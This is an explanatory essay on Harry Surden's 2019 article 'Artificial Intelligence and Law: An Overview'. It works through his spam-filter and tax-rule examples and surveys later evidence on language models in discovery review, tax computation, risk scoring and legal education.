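# Harry Surden's "Artificial Intelligence and Law: An Overview" (2019)

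## The article and its explanation of how AI works

Harry Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Law: An Overview* introduces artificial intelligence (AI) to lawyers and other readers without technical training. The *Georgia State University Law Review* published the 33-page article on June 1, 2019. Surden explains how AI systems work, then discusses their use in law by attorneys, government officials, and the people and companies that the law governs. He says he aims to give a "realistic, demystified view of AI". He contrasts this with legal writing about machines that do not exist yet, which he thinks distracts policymakers from existing problems. He prefers to look no more than about five years ahead, and says in a footnote that most authors, himself included, are poor at predicting technology beyond that.

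Surden presented at the review's symposium, Legal Intelligence Through Artificial Intelligence, on April 5, 2019, as his law school, Colorado Law, announced in *Surden to Present at 2019 Georgia State University Law Review Symposium*. The review had invited work on legal analytics, including predictive technology and market forecasting, according to Brandon Kopp's *Call for Submissions*. Surden's article is the general introduction in Georgia State University Law Review's *Volume 35, Issue 4* (2019), while several of the other seven articles are for specialists, on subjects such as forecasting the outcome of bankruptcy cases or using software to extract meaning from legal texts.

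Surden worked as a software engineer at Cisco Systems and Bloomberg before his academic career, according to his faculty page, Colorado Law's *Harry Surden*. In 2006 he helped found CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics. There he worked on a prototype that let architects automatically check whether their electronic designs met local building codes, according to Colorado Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, a profile from spring 2019. This work gave him practical experience of putting law into a form that a computer can apply. He had also explained machine learning to lawyers before, in *Machine Learning and Law* (2014), which uses the same spam filter example that is at the center of the 2019 article.

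### A definition that starts from human tasks

Surden describes AI as the use of technology to automate tasks that "normally require human intelligence", a phrase he takes from a dictionary. His examples are chess, translation and driving. People reason and plan when they play chess, and they watch the road and make judgments about it when they drive. The definition depends on what the task requires of a person, not on how the machine does it.

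Surden admits that his definition, which starts from human performance, misses some AI systems that do work no person could do, such as spotting credit card fraud among billions of transactions. He still judges it good enough for his purposes, and he kept it in *ChatGPT, AI Large Language Models, and Law* (2024), with a few additions and the same exception. He does not discuss the fact that the definition also covers machines that hardly anyone calls AI. A pocket calculator fits it, for example, because long division takes thought when a person does it.

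The definition doesn't specify how AI must work, so it is compatible with Surden's central claim that AI systems often produce "useful, intelligent results without intelligence". They use heuristics, which are shortcuts that usually give the right answer. Some are patterns that software has found in data, and others are knowledge that people have encoded. Surden argues that neither kind resembles human thinking. He uses the term Strong AI only for machines whose thinking matches or surpasses that of people, and in 2019 he regarded such machines as only an aspiration.

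### Machine learning: the spam filter

Machine learning means building a system by having software find patterns in data, instead of writing its decision rules by hand. Surden warns that "learning" is a rough metaphor, because such a system resembles a human learner only in that it gets better at a task as it processes more data.

Surden's example is the spam filter in an ordinary e-mail program. Each time a user marks a message as spam, the software gains a labeled example. It compares how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail. With 100 labeled examples, it might find that 80% of the e-mails containing "free" are spam, compared with 5% of all e-mails. It then sends new messages containing that word to the spam folder. Although people decided that the software should count words, no programmer specified that "free" was suspicious. For this reason, Surden says that such algorithms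 can, in some sense, program themselves.

Surden stops at the comparison of 80% with 5%. The arithmetic he leaves out shows how strong the signal is and how a filter combines one signal with another. It is easiest in odds, the number of spam messages for each wanted one. At a spam rate of 5% there is 1 spam message for every 19 wanted ones, so the odds are 1 to 19. Among messages with "free" they are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The word has multiplied the odds by

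4 ÷ (1/19) = 76.

This factor means that "free" is 76 times as common in spam as in wanted mail. If 500 of 10,000 e-mails are spam and 200 of those 500 contain the word, then 50 of the 9,500 wanted messages must also contain it to produce Surden's 80%. The word therefore appears in 40% of the spam and about 0.53% of the wanted mail, a ratio of about 76 to 1.

A filter that acted on "free" alone would still make a lot of mistakes, since one in five of the messages it diverted would be wanted mail. More signals help. After another 100 marked e-mails, Surden's imaginary software detects that messages from Belarus are much more likely than others to be spam. He gives no figure. Assume, purely for illustration, that 85% of them are. The odds for a message from Belarus are then 85 to 15, about 5.67 to 1, which is 107.7 times the starting odds. A message that contains "free" and also comes from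 Belarus gets both factors:

(1/19) × 76 × 107.7 ≈ 431 to 1.

That is a probability of about 99.8%, and only one in 432 such messages would be wanted mail.

The multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent. Within spam, messages with "free" must be no more and no less likely than other messages to come from Belarus, and the same must hold within wanted mail. Real signals often overlap. If every e-mail from Belarus contained "free", the word would add nothing to what the country already indicates, and the probability would be 85%. Filters that assume independence anyway are called naive Bayes classifiers, which Surden lists among the common techniques without explaining them. Their percentages can be far too close to 0% or 100%, but they often still sort mail well because a message only has to fall on the right side of a cutoff.

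Surden uses the example to show that the filter reaches the verdict a person would have reached, without understanding what "free" means or what a country is. This is plainly right for a program that counts words. The example cannot settle whether the same is true of every system that finds patterns in data, because a much larger system might form something closer to a concept. Surden's own wording has softened a little. In 2019 he called AI systems "decidedly not intelligent thinking machines". In the 2024 essay he considers it "quite likely" that the newer language systems do not understand language in a way comparable to people, and he puts "understand" in quotation marks.

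### Rules-based AI: the tax bracket

In rules-based AI, also called symbolic AI or knowledge representation, people write facts and rules in a form that a computer can apply, and the computer draws conclusions from them. An expert system is a rules-based program that encodes specialists' knowledge of one field. Surden gives a medical example, a rule that a patient with symptoms X and Y probably has condition Z. His legal example is the tax-preparation program TurboTax, whose developers worked with tax attorneys to turn provisions of the tax code into rules.

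He shows the translation on a single provision. Imagine a law that puts a marginal tax of 28% on every dollar a person earns above $91,000. A programmer, Surden writes, can express it as

If income > 91,000, then tax rate = 28%.

He says this faithfully represents the meaning of the law, and read literally it does not. Someone who earns $100,000 owes, under the provision, 28% of the $9,000 above the threshold, which is $2,520. A computer that applies the coded rate to her whole income charges her $28,000. For a person with $91,001, the one dollar over the line costs $25,480 instead of 28 cents. The code has lost the word "marginal", and with it the instruction to tax only the part above the line. A better version would be

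If income > 91,000, then tax = 28% × (income − 91,000); otherwise tax = 0.

Even this covers one bracket only, and the rest of the program has to add the tax on the income below it.

Surden calls the example over-simplified. One could also defend his rule by reading "tax rate" as the marginal rate and assuming that other lines of the program handle the rest of the calculation, but then those lines contain part of the law's meaning, and somebody has to know to write them. The slip is instructive because the faulty rule would run without an error message. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law And Order* that a program can be well formed and still encode a different rule from the one in the legal text.

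Real provisions are longer. Han and colleagues coded one that limits the deduction for state and local taxes for 2025. The limit is $40,000, reduced by 30% of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. A taxpayer with an income of $550,000 can therefore deduct at most $25,000. For a married person who files separately, each dollar amount in the rule is halved. This calculation fills one box on one form, and other boxes depend on the result, so a mistake in one carries through the return. OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, has more than 16,000 lines of code. Direct File, a filing system of the US Internal Revenue Service, took more than two years and $16 million to build.

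Han and colleagues tried using a large language model, a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions and write documents, to do the translation. The model wrote a small piece of code for each box. The researchers ran the code on completed returns, and when a box was wrong, the model rewrote the piece that caused the error. They then stopped changing the program and tested it on 51 accountant-prepared returns that had not been used to correct it. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 66% of these returns right when it worked them out directly with the help of web search, while the program it had written and corrected got all of them right. A simpler debugging routine also brought GPT-6 to 100%, and it did better than the researchers' own method with some other models, so writing the rules out and testing them probably matters most.

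The result has two limitations. Han and colleagues point out that agreement on a set of sample returns does not prove the code right for every taxpayer. They also worked from tax forms and instructions, which require much less legal interpretation than the statute because officials have already done much of it.

### What each method needs and where it breaks

Surden calls rules-based AI top-down, because people supply every decision rule in advance, and machine learning bottom-up, because the software derives its rules from examples. Machine learning needs a great deal of good, machine-readable data, and Surden notes that law has little of this outside particular niches. Rules-based AI needs experts and their time. In *AI and law* (2025), a survey of the field, University of Liverpool computer scientist Katie Atkinson writes that rules-based systems are hard to scale up because they depend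 on legal experts.

Learned and rules-based systems also fail in different ways. A learned system fails when its training data are scarce, poor, or unlike the case it is given. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's mail has no count for a word that spammers started using this morning. A rules-based system fails when its designers did not foresee a case. Surden describes a rule that marks every charge on a certain credit card as a business expense, so that a computer can give thousands of charges the right tax treatment at once. If the owner pays for a family dinner with that card, the program will deduct the dinner too, unless someone has written an exception. *How AI Learned to Talk* (2024), a post that Surden co-wrote, calls such systems "brittle". Vague legal terms also cause trouble for rules-based systems, because no one can list in advance everything that counts as "reasonable".

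An important advantage of rules in law is that a person can trace a conclusion back through the rules that produced it, whereas the patterns inside a large learned system are hard to interpret even for its makers. A computer can also link rules into long chains and find contradictions that a human reader would miss. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) supports Surden on this last point. In work on the US tax code, it reports that language models helped turn the statute into formal rules, but that a logic program was needed to find its inconsistencies reliably.

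### Hybrids and the human in the loop

Many systems combine the two methods. Surden's example is the self-driving car, which learns most of its driving from data. Its developers also write some behavior by hand, such as stopping at a stop sign, and people mark the positions of those signs on the car's maps. Developers have since shifted further toward learning. In his 2024 keynote address, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, Surden says that they no longer rely mainly on lists of written rules, because driving is too complex for such rules to cover.

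His other kind of hybrid is a system with a human in the loop, which works by itself where it can and leaves difficult or sensitive decisions to a person. Surden again uses the example of a self-driving car. Driving has what engineers call a long tail of rare situations, too many to train for. Police may, for instance, send traffic over a sidewalk to get around an accident. A car that cannot handle this contacts a call center, where an employee looks through its sensors, steers it past the obstruction and hands control back. Surden gives two reasons for the design. The decision may be beyond the machine's current abilities, or society may think it wrong for a machine to make it, which better technology would not change.

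*Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law*, by Floris Bex, describes a mixed legal AI system that the Dutch police have used since 2018 to handle reports of online trade fraud, of which there are more than 60,000 a year. Language-processing software extracts the basic facts from a citizen's report, and a set of rules based on the Dutch criminal code and police policy then determines whether the case may be fraud.

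*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests an approach that combines both of Surden's hybrids. The researchers gave language models 100 invented tax cases and the relevant statutes. When OpenAI's o3 worked out the tax directly, it got 56 cases right and 44 wrong. When it had to write the rules and facts as a logic program for a separate engine to run, it got 75 right and 15 wrong. The other 10 programs failed to run properly, and the researchers counted those cases as ones for a human tax professional. With DeepSeek-R1, the same change cut wrong answers from 26 to 10, but correct answers also fell from 74 to 38 because so many programs failed. The gain with that model came from identifying cases to pass to a human.

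### From rules to learning

Surden traces the idea of applying mathematics to law back to Gottfried Leibniz, a seventeenth-century mathematician who had trained as a lawyer. The modern field began with a rules-based approach. From the 1970s through the 1990s, researchers, most of them in university laboratories and many in Europe, tried to model legislation and legal argument in a form that computers could process. The International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law has met regularly since at least 1987. Surden says that after about 2000 the field, like AI research in general, turned to machine learning, and startups began to produce many of the applications.

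Surden does not say why rule-based systems declined. Bex, who divides the two methods similarly, explains that legal expert systems attracted much interest early on but lost it in the 1990s, when they failed to meet inflated expectations. Entering all the relevant knowledge took too long, and the programs handled ordinary language and vague concepts poorly. Bex says machine learning became dominant in the field in 2015, well after Surden's date. The two accounts are consistent if the shift began around 2000 and took about fifteen years.

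Large language models, which reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022, count as machine learning in Surden's scheme because they learn language from patterns in text. Rules-based programs still calculate income tax and apply companies' personnel policies. In research from 2025 and 2026, they also do the exact calculation in hybrid systems, after a language model has read the facts or drafted the rules.

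## Who uses AI in law: lawyers, officials and the people the law governs

Surden groups the legal uses of AI by user. The first group is lawyers, who practice law. The second is officials who create or apply it, such as judges, legislators, agency staff and police. The third is everyone the law governs, including the people and companies that use legal tools such as contracts to run their own affairs. The table lists the uses he describes, as of 2019. Where he does not name a method or the person who decides, the entry is based on how such systems usually work.

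| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Main method | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawyers** | | | | |
| Predictive coding | Labeled examples, then the remaining documents | Documents likely to be relevant | Machine learning | Attorney |
| Contract review | A large set of contracts | Issues for attention | Machine learning | Attorney |
| Document assembly | Details of a transaction | A template or first draft | Either | Attorney |
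| Legal research | A question and a body of legal texts | Related sources | Machine learning | Attorney |
| Outcome prediction | Data on past cases | Odds of winning | Machine learning | Attorney and client |
| **Officials** | | | | |
| Risk scores | Past crime data and facts about a defendant | A number | Machine learning | Judge |
| Benefits systems | An applicant's details | An approval, a refusal or a recommendation | Rules | Official, or the program alone |
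| Predictive policing | Past crime data | Likely places and times of crime | Machine learning | Police |
| Facial recognition | An image and a database of photos | A possible match | Machine learning | Police |
| **The governed** | | | | |
| Compliance systems | A planned activity | A warning or a go-ahead | Rules | Company |
| Computable contracts | Coded terms and market data | A trade or payment | Rules | The program, on terms the parties chose |
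| Self-help tools | A person's answers to questions | Basic legal information or a letter | Rules | That person |

### Predictive coding as the model case

During discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents. Attorneys used to read every document and mark whether it was relevant and whether it was protected by a privilege, such as the one for confidential legal advice. Electronic records made this impractical because a single lawsuit could involve hundreds of thousands of documents, sometimes millions. Predictive coding became available in the mid-2000s.

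In Surden's example, a sexual harassment case, attorneys label some e-mails as relevant or irrelevant. The software finds words that are more common in the relevant ones, much as a spam filter does, and uses them to score the unread e-mails. The scores can be used to rank the e-mails or, with a cutoff, to filter them. Surden describes only filtering, in which the software removes documents that are very likely irrelevant and attorneys judge the rest. In another version, attorneys work down the ranking from the top while the software keeps updating it, and they stop when relevant documents become rare.

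Surden treats this as the model case because the work divides so clearly between software and lawyers. Harassing e-mails tend to share words, so software can find a pattern. Whether a particular e-mail helps the case depends on the law, the facts and the lawyers' strategy, which he thought software could not weigh. He writes that "the computer typically does not have the last word". He expected the same division elsewhere in legal practice, with machines taking over repetitive work and attorneys still making the judgments.

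Even in 2019, attorneys had the last word only on documents that passed the software's filter and on any below the cutoff that they happened to check in a sample. The software's decision was final for the rest.

In 2026 LinkedIn was defending an antitrust class action, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, and planned to use software to decide which of 204,444 documents were responsive, meaning that they fell within what the other side had requested. The software would make the final decision on both responsive and non-responsive documents, and people would check only samples from each category. The review tool, Relativity aiR, runs on an OpenAI language model. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, users describe in ordinary language what they are looking for instead of training the tool on labeled documents. For each document, the model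 returns a recommendation, a rationale and citations to the text.

The plaintiffs objected to LinkedIn's use of search terms to narrow the collection first, and they asked for error rates. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler rejected their demands on June 30, 2026. The plaintiffs never challenged the plan to let the model make the final decisions. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, describes the ruling as the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. In 2012, as a judge, Peck wrote the first opinion approving predictive coding. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, emphasize that the court applied the usual standards of relevance and proportionality and did not declare that it was approving AI. Their reading is safer because nobody had asked the judge to decide whether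 a model may make the final decisions. The order also does not bind other courts.

An attorney still has to certify that the response to a discovery request rests on a reasonable inquiry. When nobody reads most of the documents, the attorney is vouching for the instructions and the sampling. Practice also varies. ComplexDiscovery reports that in December 2025 Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted AI review as an aid to human reviewers, a use closer to what Surden describes. In LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, lawyers predicted that language models would not largely replace traditional responsiveness review in 2026.

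### How much the attorney's last word is worth

Surden assumes that the final human judgment improves the result. Cormack and Grossman (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. They reanalyzed a law firm's comparison of aiR with an older machine-learning tool on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. To measure accuracy, an expert had read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 of them responsive. The firm reported that aiR found 87.7% of the responsive documents and the older process 64.4%, which works out to 64 and 47 of the 73. But about 71% of the documents aiR selected were not responsive in the expert's view, compared with 61% for the older process.

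Cormack and Grossman object that junior lawyers had checked the older tool's selections and could reject them, while nobody had checked aiR's. With the lawyers' check applied to both, the older tool found 64% and aiR 59.5%. Without it, the older tool found 97.2% and aiR 88%, but the older tool had by then selected about three-quarters of the collection.

The check therefore cut aiR's share from 88% to 59.5%. The drop was this large because the junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive. The expert rejected 61% of the documents the lawyers had accepted. Such disagreement is common among professional reviewers. Surden is right that relevance takes judgment, but adding a person to the process does not guarantee better judgment, and what counts as an error depends on whose judgment is the standard.

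The newer technology did not clearly outperform the older one either. A method that Cormack and Grossman published in 2016 learned from 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions and performed about as well as aiR. The 2016 method also agreed with the expert more closely than the junior lawyers did. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in their own method, and the comparison covers one well-publicized matter and one set of instructions to aiR.

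### Contracts, research and predictions

Surden describes a similar division of labor in the other tools for lawyers. Before a merger, software can review a company's contracts and flag issues for an attorney. Document assembly software can supply a template, but in 2019 it typically did not produce a finished merger agreement. People have since tried to go beyond that limit with language models. Surden lists document assembly under machine learning, although many such programs use written rules to fill in a template. Research software groups legal materials that share features a reader might not notice.

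An attorney might once have relied on experience to tell a client that there was an 80% chance of an early settlement. Outcome-prediction software can now base that figure on a count of similar cases. The software has few similar cases to count when the facts are unusual, and Surden warns in a 2019 profile by his law school that prediction works poorly for such cases.

### Officials: scores, benefits and policing

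A judge deciding on bail has to estimate whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. Surden reported in 2019 that judges increasingly received a risk score from software, often a machine-learning system trained on past crime data. Some judges also used these scores in sentencing. The scores were not binding, but they often influenced judges. They raise all three of Surden's concerns about government use of AI.

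The first is bias. Surden imagines police who arrest members of some ethnic minorities more often than others for the same offense. A model trained on the arrest records will treat that difference as a difference in behavior. Suppose two neighborhoods have 1,000 residents each, and 100 people in each commit the same offense. Police arrest 60 of the offenders in one neighborhood and 30 in the other. The records show rates of 6% and 3%, so the model rates residents of the first neighborhood as twice as risky, although both groups offend equally. Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not solve the problem if the neighborhood reveals it. Checking the predictions against later arrests does not solve it either, because the biased predictions will look accurate if the police keep working the same way.

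Surden's second concern is that some systems reach results in ways that even their programmers cannot interpret. A defendant may then be unable to find out why a score is high, or to show that it rests on a mistake. Some critics want systems whose workings people can inspect, and others want systems that produce an explanation automatically. A system can meet the second demand without meeting the first. Relativity aiR, for example, gives a rationale for each recommendation, and a lawyer can check the passages it cites. But the model also generates the rationale, which does not necessarily describe the computation that led to the recommendation.

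Deference is the third concern. Surden imagines a report that gives a defendant an 80.2% chance of reoffending. The figure looks neutral and exact, and a judge may trust it too much. Even if it is correct, it means that of 1,000 people with that score, 802 will reoffend and

1,000 × (1 − 0.802) = 198

will not. A judge who detained all 1,000 to prevent new crimes would detain those 198 as well, and the score gives no way to pick them out.

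The decimal is misleading too. Suppose the estimate comes from 1,000 earlier defendants with similar characteristics, 802 of whom reoffended. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is

1.96 × √(0.802 × 0.198 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 78% or 82%. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point would take about 610,000 comparable defendants. Even this calculation assumes unbiased records. If the records count arrests, then 80.2% is the chance of another arrest, which is not the same as the chance of another crime. And no amount of data can settle how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail, because that is a choice about values.

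In benefits systems, programmers write rules about who qualifies, and the computer applies them to each applicant so that staff can process claims faster. Surden notes that some of these programs only influence the decision, while others determine it entirely. Opacity is less of a problem here because a person can read the rules. But a coding error like the one in Surden's tax example would affect every applicant the faulty rule covered. If no official reviews the results, the agency's decisions follow the programmer's interpretation of the law.

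In Surden's account, police used AI mainly in two ways. Predictive policing software looks for patterns in past crime data and forecasts where and when crimes will occur, and commanders send officers accordingly. Biased records could do more damage here than in a single bail decision, because officers sent to where earlier arrests took place will probably make more arrests there, and the next version of the model will learn from those. Police departments also used facial recognition to scan crowds, or to compare a picture of a suspect with photos of people who had previously had contact with the government. Surden cites a CNN report on its use in 2018 to identify the gunman who attacked the *Capital Gazette* newspaper.

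### The governed: compliance, contracts and DoNotPay

Companies use expert systems to help them comply with the law. An exporter, for instance, might encode trade regulations as rules that flag possible violations before a shipment leaves. The company still decides what to do, and it bears the consequences if the rules are wrong.

Computable contracts go further, because the computer carries out the agreement. Surden's example is securities trading. Suppose a contract entitles the buyer to any gain above $50 a share on 100 shares, on a fixed date. Its central term could be

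If price > 50, then payment = 100 × (price − 50); otherwise payment = 0.

If the price is $57, the computer pays $700 without anyone interpreting the contract. Finance suits this approach because prices, dates and quantities are already data, but there is no such formula for a promise to make "reasonable efforts". In the 2019 profile, Surden describes a working group he had convened at Stanford to bring computable contracts into practical use.

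Self-help tools give ordinary people answers to basic legal questions, often through a chatbot. Surden's example is DoNotPay, which he calls a basic legal expert system. Joshua Browder founded it in 2015 as a tool for contesting parking fines. The company later advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered help with lawsuits, restraining orders and divorce settlements.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, disputed these claims. Its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), describes a subscriber who used the "Sue Now" feature after an assault. The chatbot asked for only a short phrase about the incident, gave the same irrelevant reply to any further question, and then produced a half-page letter demanding money. The FTC alleges that DoNotPay had not tested the quality of most of its legal features and had no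 attorneys check them. It also alleges that Browder promised California's state bar in January 2022 to drop the "robot lawyer" claim, and that the company kept using it.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order of January 14, 2025 requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence. Browder had already announced in January 2023 that he would focus on medical bills, subscriptions and credit reports. He wrote in a post quoted by Above the Law that such matters, unlike "courtroom drama", were simple and could be handled online. The service has continued, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists it among AI tools for legal teams and still mentions small claims filings.

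The DoNotPay case reveals a weakness in relying on a human in the loop, though it does not contradict Surden, who never claimed that the service could replace a lawyer. An attorney can recognize and fix a poor draft, whereas a DoNotPay subscriber, who also has the final say on whether to send the letter, may have bought the service because she could not judge such a letter herself.

### One chatbot for all three groups

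Surden's division of users is still useful for identifying who answers for a mistake. An attorney certifies a document production, a judge is responsible for a bail decision, and a person who relies on a self-help tool may lose her claim. The division is less useful for classifying the technology. In 2019 the tools for lawyers relied mostly on machine learning and those for the governed mostly on rules, and Surden could describe a separate kind of program for nearly every use. Language models have made both distinctions less clear. DoNotPay connected its service to OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to the FTC, and Relativity aiR also runs on an OpenAI model, so one company's technology supports both a consumer's demand letter and a corporation's document review.

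Some judges consult chatbots as well. A tenant, her landlord's attorney and the judge in their dispute could all ask the same chatbot what a clause in the lease means. The attorney can check the answer against case law, and the judge can hear both sides argue about it. If the tenant has no lawyer, she may have only the chatbot's answer.

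## Which tasks suit AI, and how the article's limits have held up

Surden explains the technology partly so that lawyers can judge which of their own tasks it might take over. He says four features make a task suitable for AI: definite right answers, patterns that software can find, knowledge that people can write down for a computer, and a large gain from fast calculation. Chess has clear rules and an undisputed winner, and a computer can search billions of positions. In translation, the word "king" tends to appear near "monarch" and "sovereign", a pattern that helps software work out what it means. In medicine, doctors can tell programmers which symptoms matter for a diagnosis.

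Surden writes that AI does poorly with tasks that involve abstraction, common sense, open-ended argument, persuasion or a choice between values. For example, a city deciding which neighborhood should get a homeless shelter has to weigh competing values, and there is no correct answer to look up. Applying terms such as "reasonableness" and "goodwill" requires an understanding of meaning, which he thought AI lacked. This leaves advocacy, client counseling, policy analysis and strategy to human lawyers.

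Surden writes that automating value choices tends to be "both ineffective and possibly inappropriate". A more capable machine could disprove the claim that it is ineffective, but whether it is appropriate is a question of who ought to decide.

### Go, Strong AI and the five-year horizon

AI had recently beaten a grandmaster at the board game Go, but Surden warns against inferring that the same technology would automate creative legal argument. Go has fixed rules and a winner. The AI of the time was also narrow, meaning each system did well only at the kind of task it was built for.

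Taken literally, the warning was sound. The systems that first wrote passable legal documents came from a different line of work, in which developers trained models on enormous amounts of text. How far skill at games carries over to open-ended work was still an open question in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, in which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists such transfer as something to watch for. But a lawyer could easily have wrongly concluded from the warning that machine-written legal argument was a long way off.

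Surden also saw little evidence that Strong AI was close, by which he meant five to ten years away, or between 2024 and 2029. He described a computer that could converse about any abstract topic, such as philosophy, and operate as a fully independent mind. ChatGPT could hold such conversations when it was released in 2022. In a 2025 interview, CU Boulder's *How to Embrace AI*, Surden says that AI is now "much closer to that vision", but he still calls the models "simulation machines" that do not think. His estimate looks too cautious if Strong AI requires human-level performance, but if it requires thought, test scores alone can't show whether the estimate was wrong.

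Surden advised that policy should look no more than about five years ahead, a period he considered reasonably predictable. ChatGPT appeared within that period, three and a half years after the article. In his 2024 keynote, he cuts the span of reliable prediction to one or two years, and even then he trusts only general trends, such as models becoming cheaper and more capable.

The shorter span strengthens his warning about forecasts but makes the policy advice harder to follow. A statute can take more than two years to pass and come into force, so one written only for present technology may be out of date when it takes effect. In the CU Boulder interview, Surden recommends being cautious about regulating early and continuing to monitor. That approach suits harms that build up slowly and can be put right much better than sudden or irreversible ones.

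### The essay, the merger agreement and the apple

In 2019 Surden doubted that earlier texts contained statistical patterns that would let software write an original, persuasive essay on an arbitrary topic. His keynote explains how language models came to do something close to this. Developers train a model on a vast number of documents, including merger agreements, and it learns what documents of each type have in common, so it can write new variations. AI does need patterns, as he argued, but more of writing has them than he thought.

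There is also experimental evidence on persuasion. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had law students complete six legal tasks and found that AI tools did exceptionally well at drafting persuasive letters and analyzing complaints. The trial involved 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. The students worked with the tools, so the result does not show what the software would have written alone. A letter for a client is also a narrower task than an essay on any subject.

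It is harder to say whether Surden's 2019 remark that software typically does not produce a finished merger contract still holds. In the keynote, Surden asks OpenAI's GPT-4o for a merger agreement between two fictional companies and gets a comprehensive draft almost instantly. He compares it to a junior attorney's rough first draft and says it is incomplete and contains errors. A lawyer still has to finish the document, as the 2019 remark implies, but now starts from a full draft instead of a template.

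To test common sense, Surden asked GPT-3, a leading model in early 2022, how many legs an apple has, and it answered four. He chose a question that a toddler could answer but that nobody was likely to have answered online, so that the model could not repeat an answer from its training data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered it and most of his similar questions correctly. GPT-3 had also failed to produce a coherent motion for summary judgment, a request to decide a case without a trial. By March 2023, GPT-4 could write a good one in the format that federal courts use.

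Surden admits that "most researchers, myself included" had thought such models were many years off. He estimates that AI made five to ten years of expected progress in a single year.

A few hand-picked questions are a poor measure of common sense in general, even when two models answer them very differently. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that current benchmarks concentrate on abilities that AI has already mastered and leave common-sense and social reasoning largely unmeasured. If they are right, researchers can say that AI's common sense has improved, but not by how much.

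### Law students with and without AI

The first experiments with GPT-4 fitted Surden's criteria well. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), Choi and Schwarcz found that GPT-4 helped students with simple multiple-choice questions on law exams but not with complex essays. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz then ran a randomized trial with 59 students on realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

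Later results are stronger. In April 2026, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, a randomized trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. They expected that students who used AI to digest legal materials would reason worse once they lost access to it.

According to the instructions quoted in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar topic, servitudes on personal property (restrictions that bind later owners of an object), and write a memo setting out the rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Everyone then took a ten-minute closed-book quiz without AI. They next had an hour, again without AI, to apply the rule to a client's situation, recommend arguments and rebut the other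 side's. In the last 20 minutes, they all used Gemini to revise this second memo.

The students who started with AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, and finished them sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. Their second memos, written without AI, were also better. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that this second advantage disappears once the researchers control for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI had helped the students understand the law.

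The AI group's better notes could also explain these data, because students could consult their first memo while they wrote the second. Controlling for the quality of the first memo cannot separate better notes from better understanding. The closed-book quiz tests understanding more cleanly, but the published result is only that AI use did not reduce it.

The final revision went less well. Students with weak memos improved them, but those with strong memos often made them worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students let Gemini blur their precise wording, though he calls this speculation. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) draws a distinction close to Surden's, between legal work where the framework is fixed in advance, such as applying a test to new facts, and work where the lawyer has to construct the framework, such as counseling a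 client through an emotionally difficult dispute. The Minnesota tasks all had frameworks fixed in advance.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomized trial on a more routine job, reviewing requests for judgment in debt collection cases. A purpose-built AI tool significantly improved speed and accuracy.

### Law professors against AI

All these trials measured people using AI. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compared AI directly with experts, both on simple recall and on the kinds of questions Surden thought unsuitable for AI. Sixteen contracts professors from 14 US law schools supplied questions that students might ask after class. The researchers chose 40, ten each on cases or statutes, doctrine, hypothetical disputes and policy. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Gemini 2.5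 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the course's casebook, each answered all 40. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student.

The professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's 75.33% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of professors' answers. Only one professor won more than half of the comparisons with the AI systems, at 51.15%.

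The results by type of question bear most directly on the 2019 criteria. Gemini's lead barely varied, though it should have been smaller on policy arguments than on recalling cases if AI's strength depended on definite answers. It won 77.17% of comparisons on cases and statutes and 74.24% on hypotheticals, with policy in between. Professors who judged the same pair of answers also agreed most often on policy, about 77% of the time. Sarath Sanga, a co-author, says in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) that two opposing legal arguments can both be good. Yet lawyers evidently share a sense of what makes an argument good, and a model can learn that from text even when a question has no single correct answer.

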